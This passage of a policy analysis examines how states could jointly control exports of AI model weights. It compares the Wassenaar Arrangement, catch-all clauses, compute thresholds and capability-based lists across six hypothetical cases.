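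Commerce's next major rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), dealt with foreign data centers that rent out advanced chips. It did not change the status of API access to American models set by the June letters. Foreign customers can use Fable 5 without a license, though Commerce claims it can change that with another letter.

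## How groups of states coordinate export controls

The United States could restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by itself in June 2026 because an American company controlled all access to both models. Keeping a whole class of model weights away from certain buyers would be much harder to do alone. A French or South Korean developer with a comparable model could sell copies to the customers that American companies had to turn away. BIS repealed its foreign direct product rule for weights in November 2026, so the United States would often have no legal authority over such a sale.

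Governments have long coordinated export controls on machine tools, chemicals and missile parts, mainly through plurilateral regimes, in which a limited group of states agree to apply similar controls. Of these regimes, the Wassenaar Arrangement covers the widest range of dual-use technology.

### How the Wassenaar Arrangement works

During the Cold War, Western states coordinated their restrictions on exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called COCOM. Its 17 members closed it in March 1994 and invited former opponents, including Russia, to help design a replacement. The replacement, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began operating in 1996 with 33 members. Unlike COCOM, it "will not be directed against any state or group of states," according to its *Basic Documents* (2015).

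The Wassenaar Arrangement now has 42 members, according to its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). They include the United States, Russia, India, Japan and every EU country except Cyprus. China, the only country besides the United States with many leading AI developers, is not a member. Neither are Israel, Singapore, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates.

Members agree on a list of weapons and a list of dual-use items, and they update both by consensus, so any member can block a change. Each government then writes the lists into its own law and decides for itself which exports to license. The WTO describes the decisions as politically binding, meaning that members have promised to follow them but no treaty requires it.

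Members also tell each other about exports they have refused. For the more sensitive dual-use items, a member must report each refusal within 60 days, naming the buyer, the stated use and the reason. For other dual-use items, it reports totals twice a year. Another member may still approve the same sale. If it approves an essentially identical sale of a sensitive item within three years of the refusal, it must inform the others within 60 days of the approval.

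If the members had listed model weights as a sensitive item, Japan could refuse to let a developer send a copy to a company in Malaysia, and Italy could still license the same sale. Japan might not hear about it for two months, and by then the buyer would have a complete working copy.

The reporting rules also cover only exports to countries outside the arrangement. If Italy refused to send the weights to a company in Russia, it would not have to report the refusal, because Russia is a member.

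Wassenaar's 2006 guidelines on electronic and oral transfers of technology recommend that each member define in national law what counts as exporting something without physical form and when the export takes place. Wassenaar has not settled this itself, so two members could adopt the same entry for weights and disagree about whether it covers a foreign engineer who logs in to a server.

### What Russia's veto has blocked

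Russia has used the consensus rule to keep several new technologies off the dual-use list. They include quantum technology, equipment for making and testing chips, and advanced computing circuits, according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025).

Members still make some changes to the lists. In December 2025 they updated the entries on lasers, imaging sensors and seabed surveying equipment, and removed some temperature sensors that no longer had military significance. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a review of 2025 by a Swedish peace research institute, describes such changes as incremental. Members keep their discussions confidential, so outsiders can't see who objected to what. But the results suggest that Russia accepts technical maintenance and blocks controls on the new technologies that its rivals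 most want to restrict. Russia would probably also object to an entry for the weights of advanced AI models.

Admitting new members also requires consensus. The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025) quotes a Montenegrin government document that says Russia has obstructed the admission of new members for some time, even though Montenegro meets all the conditions. Several countries that host large data centers are outside the arrangement, and Russia could block them from joining.

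In January 2024, American and European officials discussed whether to exclude Russia from the Wassenaar Arrangement or carry on without it. A think tank called the idea "Wassenaar minus one" (WorldECR, 2024). Expelling Russia would presumably need Russia's consent, since members take all decisions by consensus. The others could set up a new body, but they would have to negotiate its rules and might lose members that did not want to choose sides. SIPRI found no significant effort in 2025 to dismantle the existing regimes, and reads this as a sign that many states still value them.

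### Promises to adopt catch-all clauses

Wassenaar members keep their existing catch-all clauses even when a new list entry is vetoed. In 2003 they agreed on a "Statement of Understanding on Control of Non-Listed Dual-Use Items," which the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Compilation of Best Practice Documents* (2018) still included, with the label "Catch-all."

Under this understanding, members agree to require authorization for an unlisted item if their authorities tell the exporter that the item is or may be intended for a military end use in certain embargoed destinations. An exporter that knows of such a use must notify the authorities, who decide whether to require authorization. The military part of the EU's catch-all clause works much the same way.

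The understanding covers destinations under a binding UN arms embargo, which are very unlikely to include China or Russia because both can veto UN embargoes. It also covers regional embargoes that a member is bound by or has voluntarily agreed to follow. That wording could cover the EU's 1989 declaration on China, which the EU's own regulation probably does not.

Each member defines military end use for itself. The suggested definition is use together with an item on that member's list of military goods. A model that guides an embargoed army's missiles would meet this definition, but a model that a spy agency uses to break into foreign companies might not, unless it works with software on that list.

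The regimes for weapons of mass destruction have similar catch-all commitments, under which members undertake to control unlisted items that may contribute to the weapons each regime covers. The Australia Group, which deals with chemical and biological weapons, added a catch-all to its guidelines in 2002, the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2003 and the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004.

UN Security Council Resolution 1540, passed in April 2004, requires every UN member to maintain effective export controls, including controls on end users, over materials related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the means of delivering them. It does not prescribe a catch-all clause, and its main purpose is to keep these weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups.

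Many governments have already promised to stop companies from knowingly selling a model for a biological weapons program, but they have made no comparable promise about cyberattacks, the risk that prompted the June 2026 order.

### The intrusion software entries

Wassenaar's members have tried once before to write a shared technical description of dangerous software. In 2013 they added entries on "intrusion software," aimed at companies that sold hacking and surveillance tools.

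*Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions ... Put Security Research and Defense At Risk* (Bratus, Locasto and Shubina, 2014) reproduces the Wassenaar definition. It covered software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures. The software also had to either extract or change data, or divert a program from its normal course so that the program carried out instructions from outside.

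Members controlled the equipment and software for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not intrusion software itself. The campaign group Privacy International defended this design in *Export controls and the implications for security research tools*, arguing that the entries covered only the systems that create, deliver and instruct the malware that infects a device, and not the malware itself, which researchers need to exchange.

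Bratus and his co-authors replied that the definition described ordinary programming. Many computers randomize where they keep the parts of a program in memory, so that an attacker can't predict where to find them. An engineer repairing a running server may use software that searches the memory for those parts, which defeats the countermeasure. Microsoft's Detours library, which redirects a running program to new code, is popular with both developers and malware authors. The drafters had exempted some finished products, such as debuggers, but not the components programmers use to build them.

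They also thought that controlling the tools would do more harm than controlling the attacks, because security research advances by automating manual work. Some researchers write programs that find a flaw and generate a working exploit for it. The exploit shows the software's maker that the flaw is serious and should be fixed first. Under the 2013 entries, a researcher could send the exploit abroad without a license but might need one to send the program that produced it.

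The control on technology created a more basic problem because a researcher who reports a flaw to a foreign company often has to explain how an attacker could use it, and that explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, said the definition included "the fundamental components of all vulnerability research," according to the Internet Governance Project's *Wassenaar turning arms control into software control* (2015).

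After Japan put the entries into its law, Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo, citing the difficulty of getting licenses in real time from several Wassenaar countries, according to eWeek's *Tech Allies Lobby to Keep U.S. Rule From Fettering Security Research*. The entries were meant to cover companies like VUPEN, a French seller of exploits. The Internet Governance Project wrote that VUPEN was widely believed to be considering a move to a country outside Wassenaar.

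The United States did not apply the entries at first. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) recounts that the bureau proposed a rule in May 2015 and received almost 300 comments. Many said that the entries covered far more than their drafters had intended and would put a heavy licensing burden on legitimate security work. The US government decided that changing its own rule would not fix a problem in the shared definition, so it went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate the definition.

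The other members turned down its main requests at their December 2016 meeting, as SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity industry remains concerned over Wassenaar Arrangement* reports. A year later they agreed to three changes:

- They replaced some of the broad wording about operating and communicating with intrusion software with "command and control," which better describes malicious tools.
- They exempted technology that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident.
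- They exempted products that only provide basic software updates and upgrades.

BIS published its rule applying the amended entries in October 2021, almost eight years after Wassenaar had adopted the first version. In the meantime, some members required licenses that the United States did not, which the arrangement did not prevent. BIS also created a license exception for exports to most destinations. It excludes many government buyers in countries of concern and does not apply if the exporter knows or has reason to know that someone will use the item to interfere with a computer system without its owner's permission. In effect, the United States added an end-user and end-use test to the shared list entry.

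The 2013 definition failed because it described techniques that both attackers and defenders use. Training compute is less ambiguous because it is a number, but states would still have to agree on what to count. Even the diffusion rule, which a single agency wrote, gave different limits for further training in its preamble and its binding text.

Members also took four years to correct the entries, although experts had explained the mistake to them within months. If the compute needed for a given level of performance kept halving every eight months, it would fall by a factor of 64 in four years, so a similar delay could leave a shared compute threshold badly out of date.

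The amended entries may already cover a few AI models. A general-purpose model is not "specially designed" to generate intrusion software, even if it does this well. A version fine-tuned to write exploits might be covered, if the authorities accept that weights are software.

### Matching controls without a vote

Since 2024 the United States and several allies have adopted some of the controls that Wassenaar could not. In September 2024 a BIS rule introduced worldwide license requirements for quantum computers and their components, advanced chip-making tools, a new transistor technology for high-performance chips, and machines that print metal parts. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg report that the rule also created License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC), which lets American companies export these items without a license to countries that have adopted equivalent controls. BIS publishes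 a table of which countries qualify for which items.

The exception gives other governments a reason to adopt the American control. Suppose the Netherlands restricts exports of a cooling system for quantum computers as strictly as the United States does. American suppliers can then ship the system to Dutch customers freely, because Dutch officials will decide whether it may go on to a third country. Russia has no vote in this, and a country can adopt the controls on some items without adopting them all. However, the United States alone decides whether a foreign control is equivalent.

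The Netherlands, France, Spain, Italy and the UK also introduced national controls, according to Mondaq's *EU updates dual-use export control list*. Articles 9 and 10 of the EU regulation, which deal with national control lists, allowed the EU countries to coordinate partially, but a Dutch control on a quantum component did not automatically apply to a company in Austria.

On 8 September 2025 the European Commission replaced much of this patchwork by updating the EU's common list, which applies in all 27 countries. It added quantum technology, chip-making and testing equipment, and advanced computing circuits, including items that Russia had blocked at Wassenaar. Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade* says, citing the Financial Times, that this was the first time since Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine that the Commission had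 acted without international consensus. The Commission argued that uniform controls would work better than national ones and treat companies more equally.

According to Mondaq, the Commission's legal basis for adding items that no regime had listed was a set of commitments that member states had made, as members of Wassenaar, to control items not yet on the shared lists. A group of states can therefore agree on a control outside the formal procedure, and the EU can still write it into EU-wide law. The same route could be open for model weights if enough EU governments made such a commitment.

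Countries with matching controls agree on which items need a license, but not on who should get one. Two countries with identical control-list entries for quantum computers can still reach opposite decisions about the same Indian buyer. Matching controls also work best when the participating countries make nearly all of the item. That is true of some chip-making tools, but not of AI models as long as Chinese developers remain outside the controls.

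### Groups chosen by the United States

The United States itself selected the 18 partners in the January 2025 diffusion rule, although they resembled the members of a regime. All but Taiwan belong to Wassenaar, but the list left out 24 other Wassenaar members, including Poland, Switzerland, India and Russia. Partner governments did not have to adopt a control on weights to be on the list. Instead, BIS applied American law directly to companies in their territory.

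This was quicker than negotiating, and BIS did not need 18 parliaments to pass similar laws. But when the United States stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025, no partner had a matching law to keep the control going. If BIS had instead offered license-free weights to countries that adopted equivalent controls, as it had done for quantum computers four months before issuing the rule, some of those controls might have outlasted the American one.

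Two newer American initiatives also bring foreign partners together around AI, but neither controls exports of weights. Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI supply chains, began with a declaration in December 2025, and its members include Japan and South Korea. The declaration sets out shared aims for protecting sensitive technology and for minerals, chips, energy and other parts of the supply chain, but it does not list any items for members to license.

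The American AI Exports Program deals with companies rather than governments. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) invited groups of companies to offer foreign buyers a complete package of hardware, data systems, AI models, security and applications. The Commerce Department promotes the packages it selects and may review their license applications sooner, but does not promise approval.

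Under the program's ownership rules, Americans must normally own and control at least 51 percent of the company that holds the rights to the model. A package can include a foreign open-weight model if a qualifying American company deploys and supports it. Models developed by companies from a "country of concern" are not allowed, which excludes Chinese models. In exceptional cases, a foreign company can supply the model for a package sold in its own country. These rules determine whose models the US government will promote. A buyer's government does not have to restrict where the weights go next, although ordinary US export law still applies to them.

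The US government has also considered requiring individual governments to give assurances in return for chips. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes a leaked BIS draft that would have applied to chip exports worldwide. Buyers of fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have faced the lightest review. Projects with more than 200,000 would have required security assurances from the host government and investment in American AI by the recipient. The US government withdrew the draft in March 2026.

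Some countries have already made such bargains. The United Arab Emirates accepted American security conditions, including removing equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei, and promised about $1.4 trillion of investment in the United States over ten years. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 advanced chips to two companies in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Such a bargain can impose much stricter conditions than Wassenaar, but it binds only two governments. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, worried that a global license requirement would serve as leverage over allies rather than as a security measure.

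### What an agreement on weights would need

An agreement to control model weights would need at least five parts. Governments already have some of them for other goods.

| Part | What exists | What is missing for weights |
|---|---|---|
| Shared definition | AI laws in the EU, California and New York that count training compute | An agreed threshold for exports, and agreement on whether weights are software or technology |
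| Shared recipients of concern | UN arms embargoes and separate national lists | A common list of companies, and a common policy on China |
| Notice of denials | Wassenaar's reports on listed items, and a looser promise to share some refusals for unlisted ones | An entry for weights, and a channel that excludes Russia |
| Promise not to undercut | Consultation before approval in the EU and in the regimes for weapons of mass destruction; notice after approval in Wassenaar | A duty to consult before any member lets weights leave |
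| Enforcement capacity | National licensing agencies, and government testing of AI models in the United States and the UK | Staff in other countries who can test models and check how companies store them |

The shared definition may be the easiest part to write, because the repealed ECCN 4E091 could serve as a first draft. Governments would find it harder to agree on the definition's purpose, since those that want to protect a lead in AI need different thresholds from those worried about terrorists.

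Members would disagree most about which recipients to restrict. The United States treats China as an arms-embargoed country, but China probably does not count as one under the EU's catch-all clause. A government's policy can also change with its wider diplomacy, as when the United States suspended its affiliates rule under the trade truce with China. If allies had agreed to a similar rule, they would have had to decide whether to suspend theirs too, even though they had received nothing in return.

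Requiring member states to consult each other before approving a sale matters more for weights than for most goods, because no member can undo the sale once the buyer has the file. The EU's consultation rule therefore suits weights better than Wassenaar's notice after approval, although the EU rule applies only when another state has already refused the sale.

Companies would do most of the enforcement, because customs officers can't stop a file that a company sends over the internet. Governments would have to rely on developers' records, security audits and tips from intelligence agencies. Only a few members would need strong enforcement agencies at first, because few countries have companies that train leading models. But members that host data centers would also have to check that the centers don't pass on the weights they store.

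### Proposals for guaranteed access

Woodward and Rogoyski worry more about allies losing access to models overnight, as happened in June 2026, than about weights reaching the wrong buyers. They propose an agreement under which producer states would publish the criteria for restrictions, consult allies in advance, make exceptions for them and offer remedies if access ends. National cyber agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and incident responders would keep access even when a producer state cut off other users. As a first step, they suggest that like-minded states agree on norms for continuous access and on restraint in using access as a weapon.

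The United States might have to offer these guarantees to get other countries to cooperate on weights. A country that depends on American models has little reason to restrict its own companies for Washington's benefit if it can still lose access without warning. It would have more reason to do so if it got secure access in return, as License Exception IEC offers for quantum technology. But the June order was an emergency measure, and governments are reluctant to promise to consult before acting in an emergency.

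Open-weight models would complicate any agreement between states. In July 2026, amid reports that the United States might restrict Chinese open-weight models, the Little Tech Association wrote to the government on behalf of 179 founders and companies. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, it asked for safeguards that depend on a model's capabilities, users and deployment rather than on whether its weights are public, and for the government to develop some of them with allies. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and other companies argued that defenders need open models as capable as those attackers use. OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite in Washington that week.

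If an agreement exempted open weights, as the diffusion rule did, buyers could still download the best Chinese models. If it covered open weights, members would have to stop their own developers from publishing them, while Chinese developers could continue to do so.

### National models as an alternative

Many governments are trying to depend less on foreign models, regardless of US assurances. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Russia, China and even Europe, an American ally, spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems.

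AI is hard for most countries to duplicate on their own. About 70 percent of the national AI projects in an index by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, have at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. Saudi Arabia plans to spend more than $100 billion on data centers but still relies on American technology. India focuses on models for its own languages rather than trying to match the leaders. For most countries, Woodward and Rogoyski recommend keeping copies of capable open-weight models and enough domestic computing power to run them. They estimate that the computing power would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, compared with billions for training a leading model.

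A few of these programs could produce models that an agreement would need to cover. The EU plans to support four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each. Even if the chips were no faster than an H100, one site running at 40 percent of its theoretical speed could perform 10^26 training operations in about a month. The host countries would then supply models that the diffusion rule was meant to control, and they would have their own companies' export sales to protect.

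The UK has chosen a smaller program. Its Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol draws about 5 megawatts, while a single leading training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. A group of British companies is using Isambard-AI to build a national model, which they planned to release with open weights in late 2026.

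## Compute thresholds and catch-all clauses tested on the same cases

A group of states that wanted to control model weights together might manage to agree on only one rule. Suppose it has to choose between a compute threshold and a catch-all clause:

- Under the threshold rule, a developer needs a license to send the weights of a closed-weight model trained with at least 10^26 operations to anyone outside the group. Companies inside the group can hold such weights without a license if their data centers meet a common security standard.
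- Under the catch-all rule, an exporter needs a license for any unpublished item if it knows, or its government tells it, that the item will serve certain purposes. These are nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, missiles, and the armed forces or military intelligence of a state the group has embargoed. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, as in the EAR.

Both rules are simplified versions of American ones, and neither covers published weights. No court or agency has decided the six cases below. The outcomes in the table and the five-point comparison after it are inferences from the wording of the rules rather than findings from the literature.

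| Case | License under the threshold rule? | License under the catch-all rule? | Can anyone stop the harm later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-weight model above 10^26 sold to a hospital group in a non-member state | Yes | No, unless there are signs of diversion | No, if someone copies the file |
| The same weights stolen from a member's data center | A thief won't apply for one | A thief won't apply for one | Only by limiting the thief's chips and outside help |
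| Small biology model sent to a suspect laboratory | No | Yes, if the developer knows of a weapons use or receives a notice | No |
| Open-weight model that a drone maker fine-tunes for target recognition | No | Not for the download; yes for selling the private version to an embargoed military | Only by withholding updates and help |
| API access for a company owned by an embargoed state's military | No | Depends on whether the rule covers services, and on what the company does | Yes, by closing the account |
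| Non-member's equally capable model offered to everyone | No | No | Only the non-member can, and only if the weights are still private |

### Who has to know what

The hospital group wants to run the model on its own machines so that patient records stay there. Under the threshold rule, the developer needs to know only how much compute it used and where the customer is based, and it knows both before it signs the contract. Officials then have to judge whether the hospitals could protect the model weights. Under the diffusion rule's presumption of denial, they would probably have refused. The hospitals could still use the model through an API, but they would have to send patient data to the developer.

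Under the catch-all rule, the developer can deliver the weights without a license if it sees no red flags. If a thief copies the file from the hospitals' servers two years later, neither the developer nor its government can get that copy back.

The threshold rule can help prevent the theft of weights from a member's data center, but it doesn't help afterward. The operator knows that it holds covered weights, so it has to meet the security standard. The catch-all rule doesn't require this security, because nobody knows of a prohibited use until the weights are gone. After a theft, members could use the catch-all rule to stop their own companies from knowingly supplying the thief. Running a large model for many users takes a lot of chips, so chip controls might limit the damage more than either rule.

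The two rules give the opposite results for the biology model. Suppose a developer trained it with 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold, and a foreign laboratory orders a private copy. The threshold rule does not apply, but the catch-all rule does if the developer knows the laboratory will use the model to design or make a biological weapon. If the laboratory refuses to explain its work, the developer has to resolve that red flag or apply for a license.

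If an intelligence agency has doubts about the laboratory but the developer does not, the government can send the developer a notice. It has to arrive before the developer sends the file, because a model this small needs few chips, which the laboratory probably already has. The danger is plausible. Gupta and Reddie cite research showing that AI systems for drug discovery can be repurposed to generate thousands of potentially lethal compounds, many of which are not on any watchlist.

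Whether anyone needs a license depends on where the drone maker is. If it is in an embargoed country and downloads an open-weight model, neither rule requires a license. If it is in a member state and keeps its fine-tuned version private, the catch-all rule covers a sale to an embargoed army. The drone maker usually meets the rule's knowledge requirement, because it built the model to recognize targets and knows who is buying it. The threshold rule still doesn't apply, since fine-tuning adds very little compute to a published model.

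The threshold rule is irrelevant to the military-owned company because no weights move. Whether the catch-all rule applies depends partly on whether members count access as something an exporter supplies. American law offers some support for including services. In a 2021 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security noted that the Export Control Reform Act directs the President to control exports, as well as Americans' activities connected with foreign military intelligence services.

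The developer would also have to find out who owns the customer and what it does. An army-owned hotel chain, for example, might use the model only to answer guests' emails. For advanced chips, the United States avoids this inquiry by looking only at where the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered. A group could apply the same test to API customers, which would be much easier to check but would also restrict many ordinary businesses. Under either test, the developer could cut off a customer as soon as it learned the truth, but the customer would keep any answers it had already received.

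Neither rule gives members control over a non-member's model. Members could claim jurisdiction over models trained on their chips, but they would have to agree to make that claim and then enforce it abroad. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes the foreign direct product rule that the United States used to make such a claim. Refusing the hospitals a license also protects nobody if they can buy an equally good model from a non-member.

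Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, expresses this point mathematically. Restricting a model delays someone only until they obtain an adequate substitute, whether by theft, distillation, an intermediary's API account or a rival's release. If the chance of getting one is constant over time, at a rate of λ per year, the probability of having one after *t* years is:

p = 1 − e^(−λt)

Commey's baseline sets λ, the rate at which each group finds substitutes, at 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After one year, 61 percent of these attackers and 50 percent of defenders would have a substitute, so the restriction would still hold back a larger share of defenders than of sophisticated attackers. It would also hold back nearly all unskilled attackers, who have few other routes. These rates are assumptions, and Commey found that each of four release policies, from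 controlled access to minimally restricted open weights, was best under some of the assumptions tested. The model can therefore show which quantities governments need to estimate, but it is not evidence that a restriction works or fails.

### The five-point comparison

To adopt the threshold rule, members have to agree on a compute threshold, how to count compute, how to treat further training, and how to change all three. To adopt the catch-all rule, they have to agree on prohibited uses and embargoed states. Most of them have already done this for weapons of mass destruction, so the biology case is the easiest place to start. They have made no similar commitment about cyberattacks, and they disagree about China, so extending the catch-all rule to both would take as much negotiation as the threshold rule.

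The threshold rule requires the developer to provide information from its own records, but other members can't easily check those records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that compute rules in the European Union and the United States have relied on developers' own figures, and that no government has an independent way to verify them or to discover a training run that a developer did not report. The catch-all rule requires information about the customer, and the exporter often has less of it than an intelligence agency does. A small member state without a large intelligence service would depend on what its partners chose to share.

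Both rules block some harmless exports and allow some dangerous ones. The threshold rule needlessly restricts the hospitals and misses the biology and targeting models. Its errors are predictable, so a hostile buyer can read the rule and order something just below the threshold. The catch-all rule misses buyers who hide their purpose, and it leads nervous companies to needlessly refuse anyone they can't easily check. Gupta and Reddie add that compute rules distribute the errors unfairly. Large companies can afford the reports and secure facilities that smaller laboratories cannot, and country tiers base access on alliances and capital rather than on evidence that a particular buyer is dangerous.

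The threshold rule goes out of date faster than the catch-all rule. According to Ansari, the compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate it grows tenfold in 20 months, so a threshold that only the largest training run could reach would by then cover models trained with a tenth of the leader's compute. Ansari cites a proposal to raise the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 operations and review it regularly, and notes that the EU's law has no formula for adjusting it automatically. In a catch-all rule, a phrase like "making a biological weapon" will mean much the same in ten years as it does now. Only the rule's lists of companies and embargoed states go out of date, and governments already update those frequently.

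The last difference is how much members have to trust each other's officials. Under the threshold rule, members can at least agree on which transfers need a license, even though each decides for itself whether to grant one. Under the catch-all rule, they have to trust each other to pass on intelligence, to send notices even when the exporter is a national champion, and not to use notices to hurt a competitor. Because notices are usually secret, a member could fail in any of these ways without its partners finding out. The opposite risk is that a government uses a notice to cut off its allies' access, as the United States did with its letter to Anthropic in June 2026.

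### Whether anyone can check use after delivery

The catch-all rule would work much better if governments could see how buyers used an item after receiving it. Ansari reviewed 20 proposed mechanisms for monitoring or controlling AI chips and rated how close each was to practical use. He concludes that chip export controls assume someone can verify end use after a sale, detect diversion through third countries and stop restricted parties from renting equivalent computers, but provide no means of doing any of this.

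Some monitoring is already possible because cloud providers record customers' chip-hours, network traffic and power consumption for billing and fraud detection. Ansari reports that classifiers using such data have distinguished AI training from other work with 95 percent accuracy, across ten types of model. Those tests involved cooperative data centers, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against customers who disguise their work. The classifiers also become less accurate when a customer spreads training over several providers. Electricity use can show that a large computing site exists, but not whether it is training AI or running a climate simulation.

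A chip that counted its own operations would give stronger evidence, and could stop when it reached a licensed limit. The Nvidia H100 already has counters for this, but they were designed for debugging, and anyone who controls the chip's firmware can access them. A purpose-built version could use small security circuits spread across the chip, each requiring a new license before allowing more work. An international agreement would need such mechanisms most, but they are among the least ready. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them.

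Ansari thinks governments should aim for hardware that reveals tampering rather than hardware that prevents it, much as nuclear inspectors rely on seals. That standard is reasonable for detecting a broken promise about chips, but it is less reassuring for weights, because the buyer could have copied the file before an inspector found the broken seal.

Even perfect chip monitoring would reveal only how much a buyer computed and perhaps whether it was training a model, not the purpose. A targeting model and a crop-inspection model can have the same design and use the same amount of power. The buyer can also move the weights to unmonitored chips. A developer could try to prevent this by encrypting the weights so that only approved chips can run them, which would also let it withdraw permission later. But the buyer would physically hold those chips, and a government-backed buyer could spend years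 trying to break their security.

For now, then, an exporter of weights has to rely almost entirely on what it learns before delivery.

### The argument for each rule

One argument for the threshold rule is that nobody can recall a copy of the weights. If officials wait for evidence about the buyer, it will sometimes arrive too late. The threshold lets them examine every transfer of the most capable models in advance, even those to buyers with clean records, and require secure storage before anything goes wrong.

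Critics can reply that this caution is justified only until a non-member offers an equally good model. After that, members lose customers and gain no security. The dangerous models may also fall below the threshold, since a newer model can reach the same ability with less compute. Supporters of the controls can answer that even a short delay is useful if governments and companies use it to repair their systems. That answer is convincing for software flaws, which can be fixed, but less so for a biological weapon, against which a year's preparation may accomplish little.

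The argument for the catch-all rule is that it restricts harm rather than technology. It does not restrict the hospitals, it covers the biology model regardless of its size, and it applies to the drone maker because of what the company sells. Members could also adopt it sooner because most already have such clauses for other goods.

The strongest objection to a catch-all clause is that it depends on someone knowing who the buyer is or how the buyer will use the weights. The buyers that governments worry about most are state agencies, which are also the best at setting up plausible front companies. An honest developer can therefore follow every instruction and still deliver the weights to one of them. Unlike a single mistaken shipment of machinery, a single mistaken transfer of weights gives the buyer everything it wanted.

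The catch-all rule covers more of the six harms, but the threshold rule protects better against an irreversible mistake. A group with a clear technical lead could reasonably choose the threshold rule and accept some needless refusals to protect that lead, but other groups have little reason to do so.

### A threshold backed by catch-all clauses

States can adopt both controls, as the United States did in the diffusion rule. The threshold then covers the leading closed-weight models, and the catch-all clauses cover known misuse of other models that aren't public. This fixes the threshold's two clearest failures, the small biology model and the private targeting model.

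It also lets officials act when the threshold goes out of date. If developers learn to build a dangerous model with 2 × 10^25 operations, a government can send them notices until the group agrees on a lower threshold. The longer that takes, though, the more the system depends on private notices rather than the published threshold. Members that chose a threshold because they distrusted each other's discretion would then be relying on that discretion.

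Adding catch-all clauses can't help the hospital group, because a second license requirement doesn't remove the first. An exception could help. The diffusion rule's exception depended on where a company had its headquarters, but a different exception could cover any customer that met a storage standard and agreed to inspections. To qualify, the hospital group would have to pay for a very secure data center, which might cost more than the model was worth to it.

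The combination also leaves API access to whatever the catch-all clause says about services, and does nothing about a non-member's model.

### An end-use clause with a numerical trigger

Section 744.24, BIS's November 2026 control on data centers that serve Chinese and other restricted companies, combines compute thresholds and catch-all clauses differently. It requires a license based on whom the data center serves, but only when those customers can use more than 12 million units of computing power.

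The main weakness of catch-all clauses is that an exporter can be honestly ignorant. The rule addresses this by presuming knowledge when a data center won't provide information about its customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains that the license requirement also binds whoever has the chips when the use changes, even if they took no part in the original sale.

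American export rules usually don't cover a foreign product that contains only a small share of controlled American parts. This exemption doesn't apply under Section 744.24 when someone in the supply chain knows of the restricted use, so the chips remain controlled even inside a foreign-made server.

A group could borrow most of these features for weights. It could treat a customer's silence about its owners as knowledge, hold later recipients to the same conditions, and keep a fine-tuned version under control along with the original. But it could not borrow the figure of 12 million units, which measures how much computing power restricted customers can use. A company with half as many chips can do roughly half as much work. Weights have no comparable quantity, because a single copy gives a customer the whole model.

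The design fits API access better. Members could require a license once customers from embargoed states used more than a certain amount of computing each month, which the developer's billing system would show. A small business that asked a few thousand questions would stay below the limit, and the developer would need to investigate only heavy users. The military-owned company could still do serious harm below the limit if it needed only one good exploit. It could also open accounts with several developers, just as Ansari warns that a customer can divide its computing among several cloud providers.

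BIS claims that an older end-use rule already covered some rented chips, but this is disputed. Countries that share an end-use clause could also face similar disputes, so they would need to agree on who interprets it. Otherwise, a company could follow its own government's interpretation and still violate a partner government's.

### A list based on tested capabilities

Gupta and Reddie make the most developed case for replacing compute thresholds with tests. They define weaponization by intended use or immediate capability, and include systems that materially help someone else cause harm or gain an advantage in conflict. They take this approach from the law of armed conflict, which judges weapons largely by their effects and foreseeable use rather than how they are built.

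They would put this into practice with tests of complete tasks:

- For chemical weapons, evaluators would check whether a model can design a new toxic molecule or a workable way to make one, not whether it can describe a nerve agent.
- For cyberattacks, the model would have to write working exploits for deliberately flawed programs in an isolated environment, and evaluators would record how long it took.
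- For military targeting, they would measure how well the model recognizes objects in overhead images when the sensor is damaged or jammed.

Each test would specify the data, the scoring, the conditions and the hardware. If a dangerous task turned out to be possible on a small group of mid-range chips, Commerce would have to update its thresholds immediately. CAISI would design the tests. Developers would submit their models to a government computing facility cut off from the internet, so that evaluators could examine them without exposing company secrets.

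This would do more to catch the missed cases than to prevent the needless refusals. The small biology model would be on the list if it could design a pathogen, and so would a private targeting model. But a leading general-purpose model that can write exploits would also be on it, whoever the customer was, so the hospitals would still need a license. The definition is harder to apply to open-weight models. Gupta and Reddie would exclude a crop-monitoring model that needs substantial retraining before it can identify military targets, but include a system that needs only slight changes. As fine-tuning gets cheaper, the definition will cover general-purpose models it once excluded, and by then anyone may already have downloaded them.

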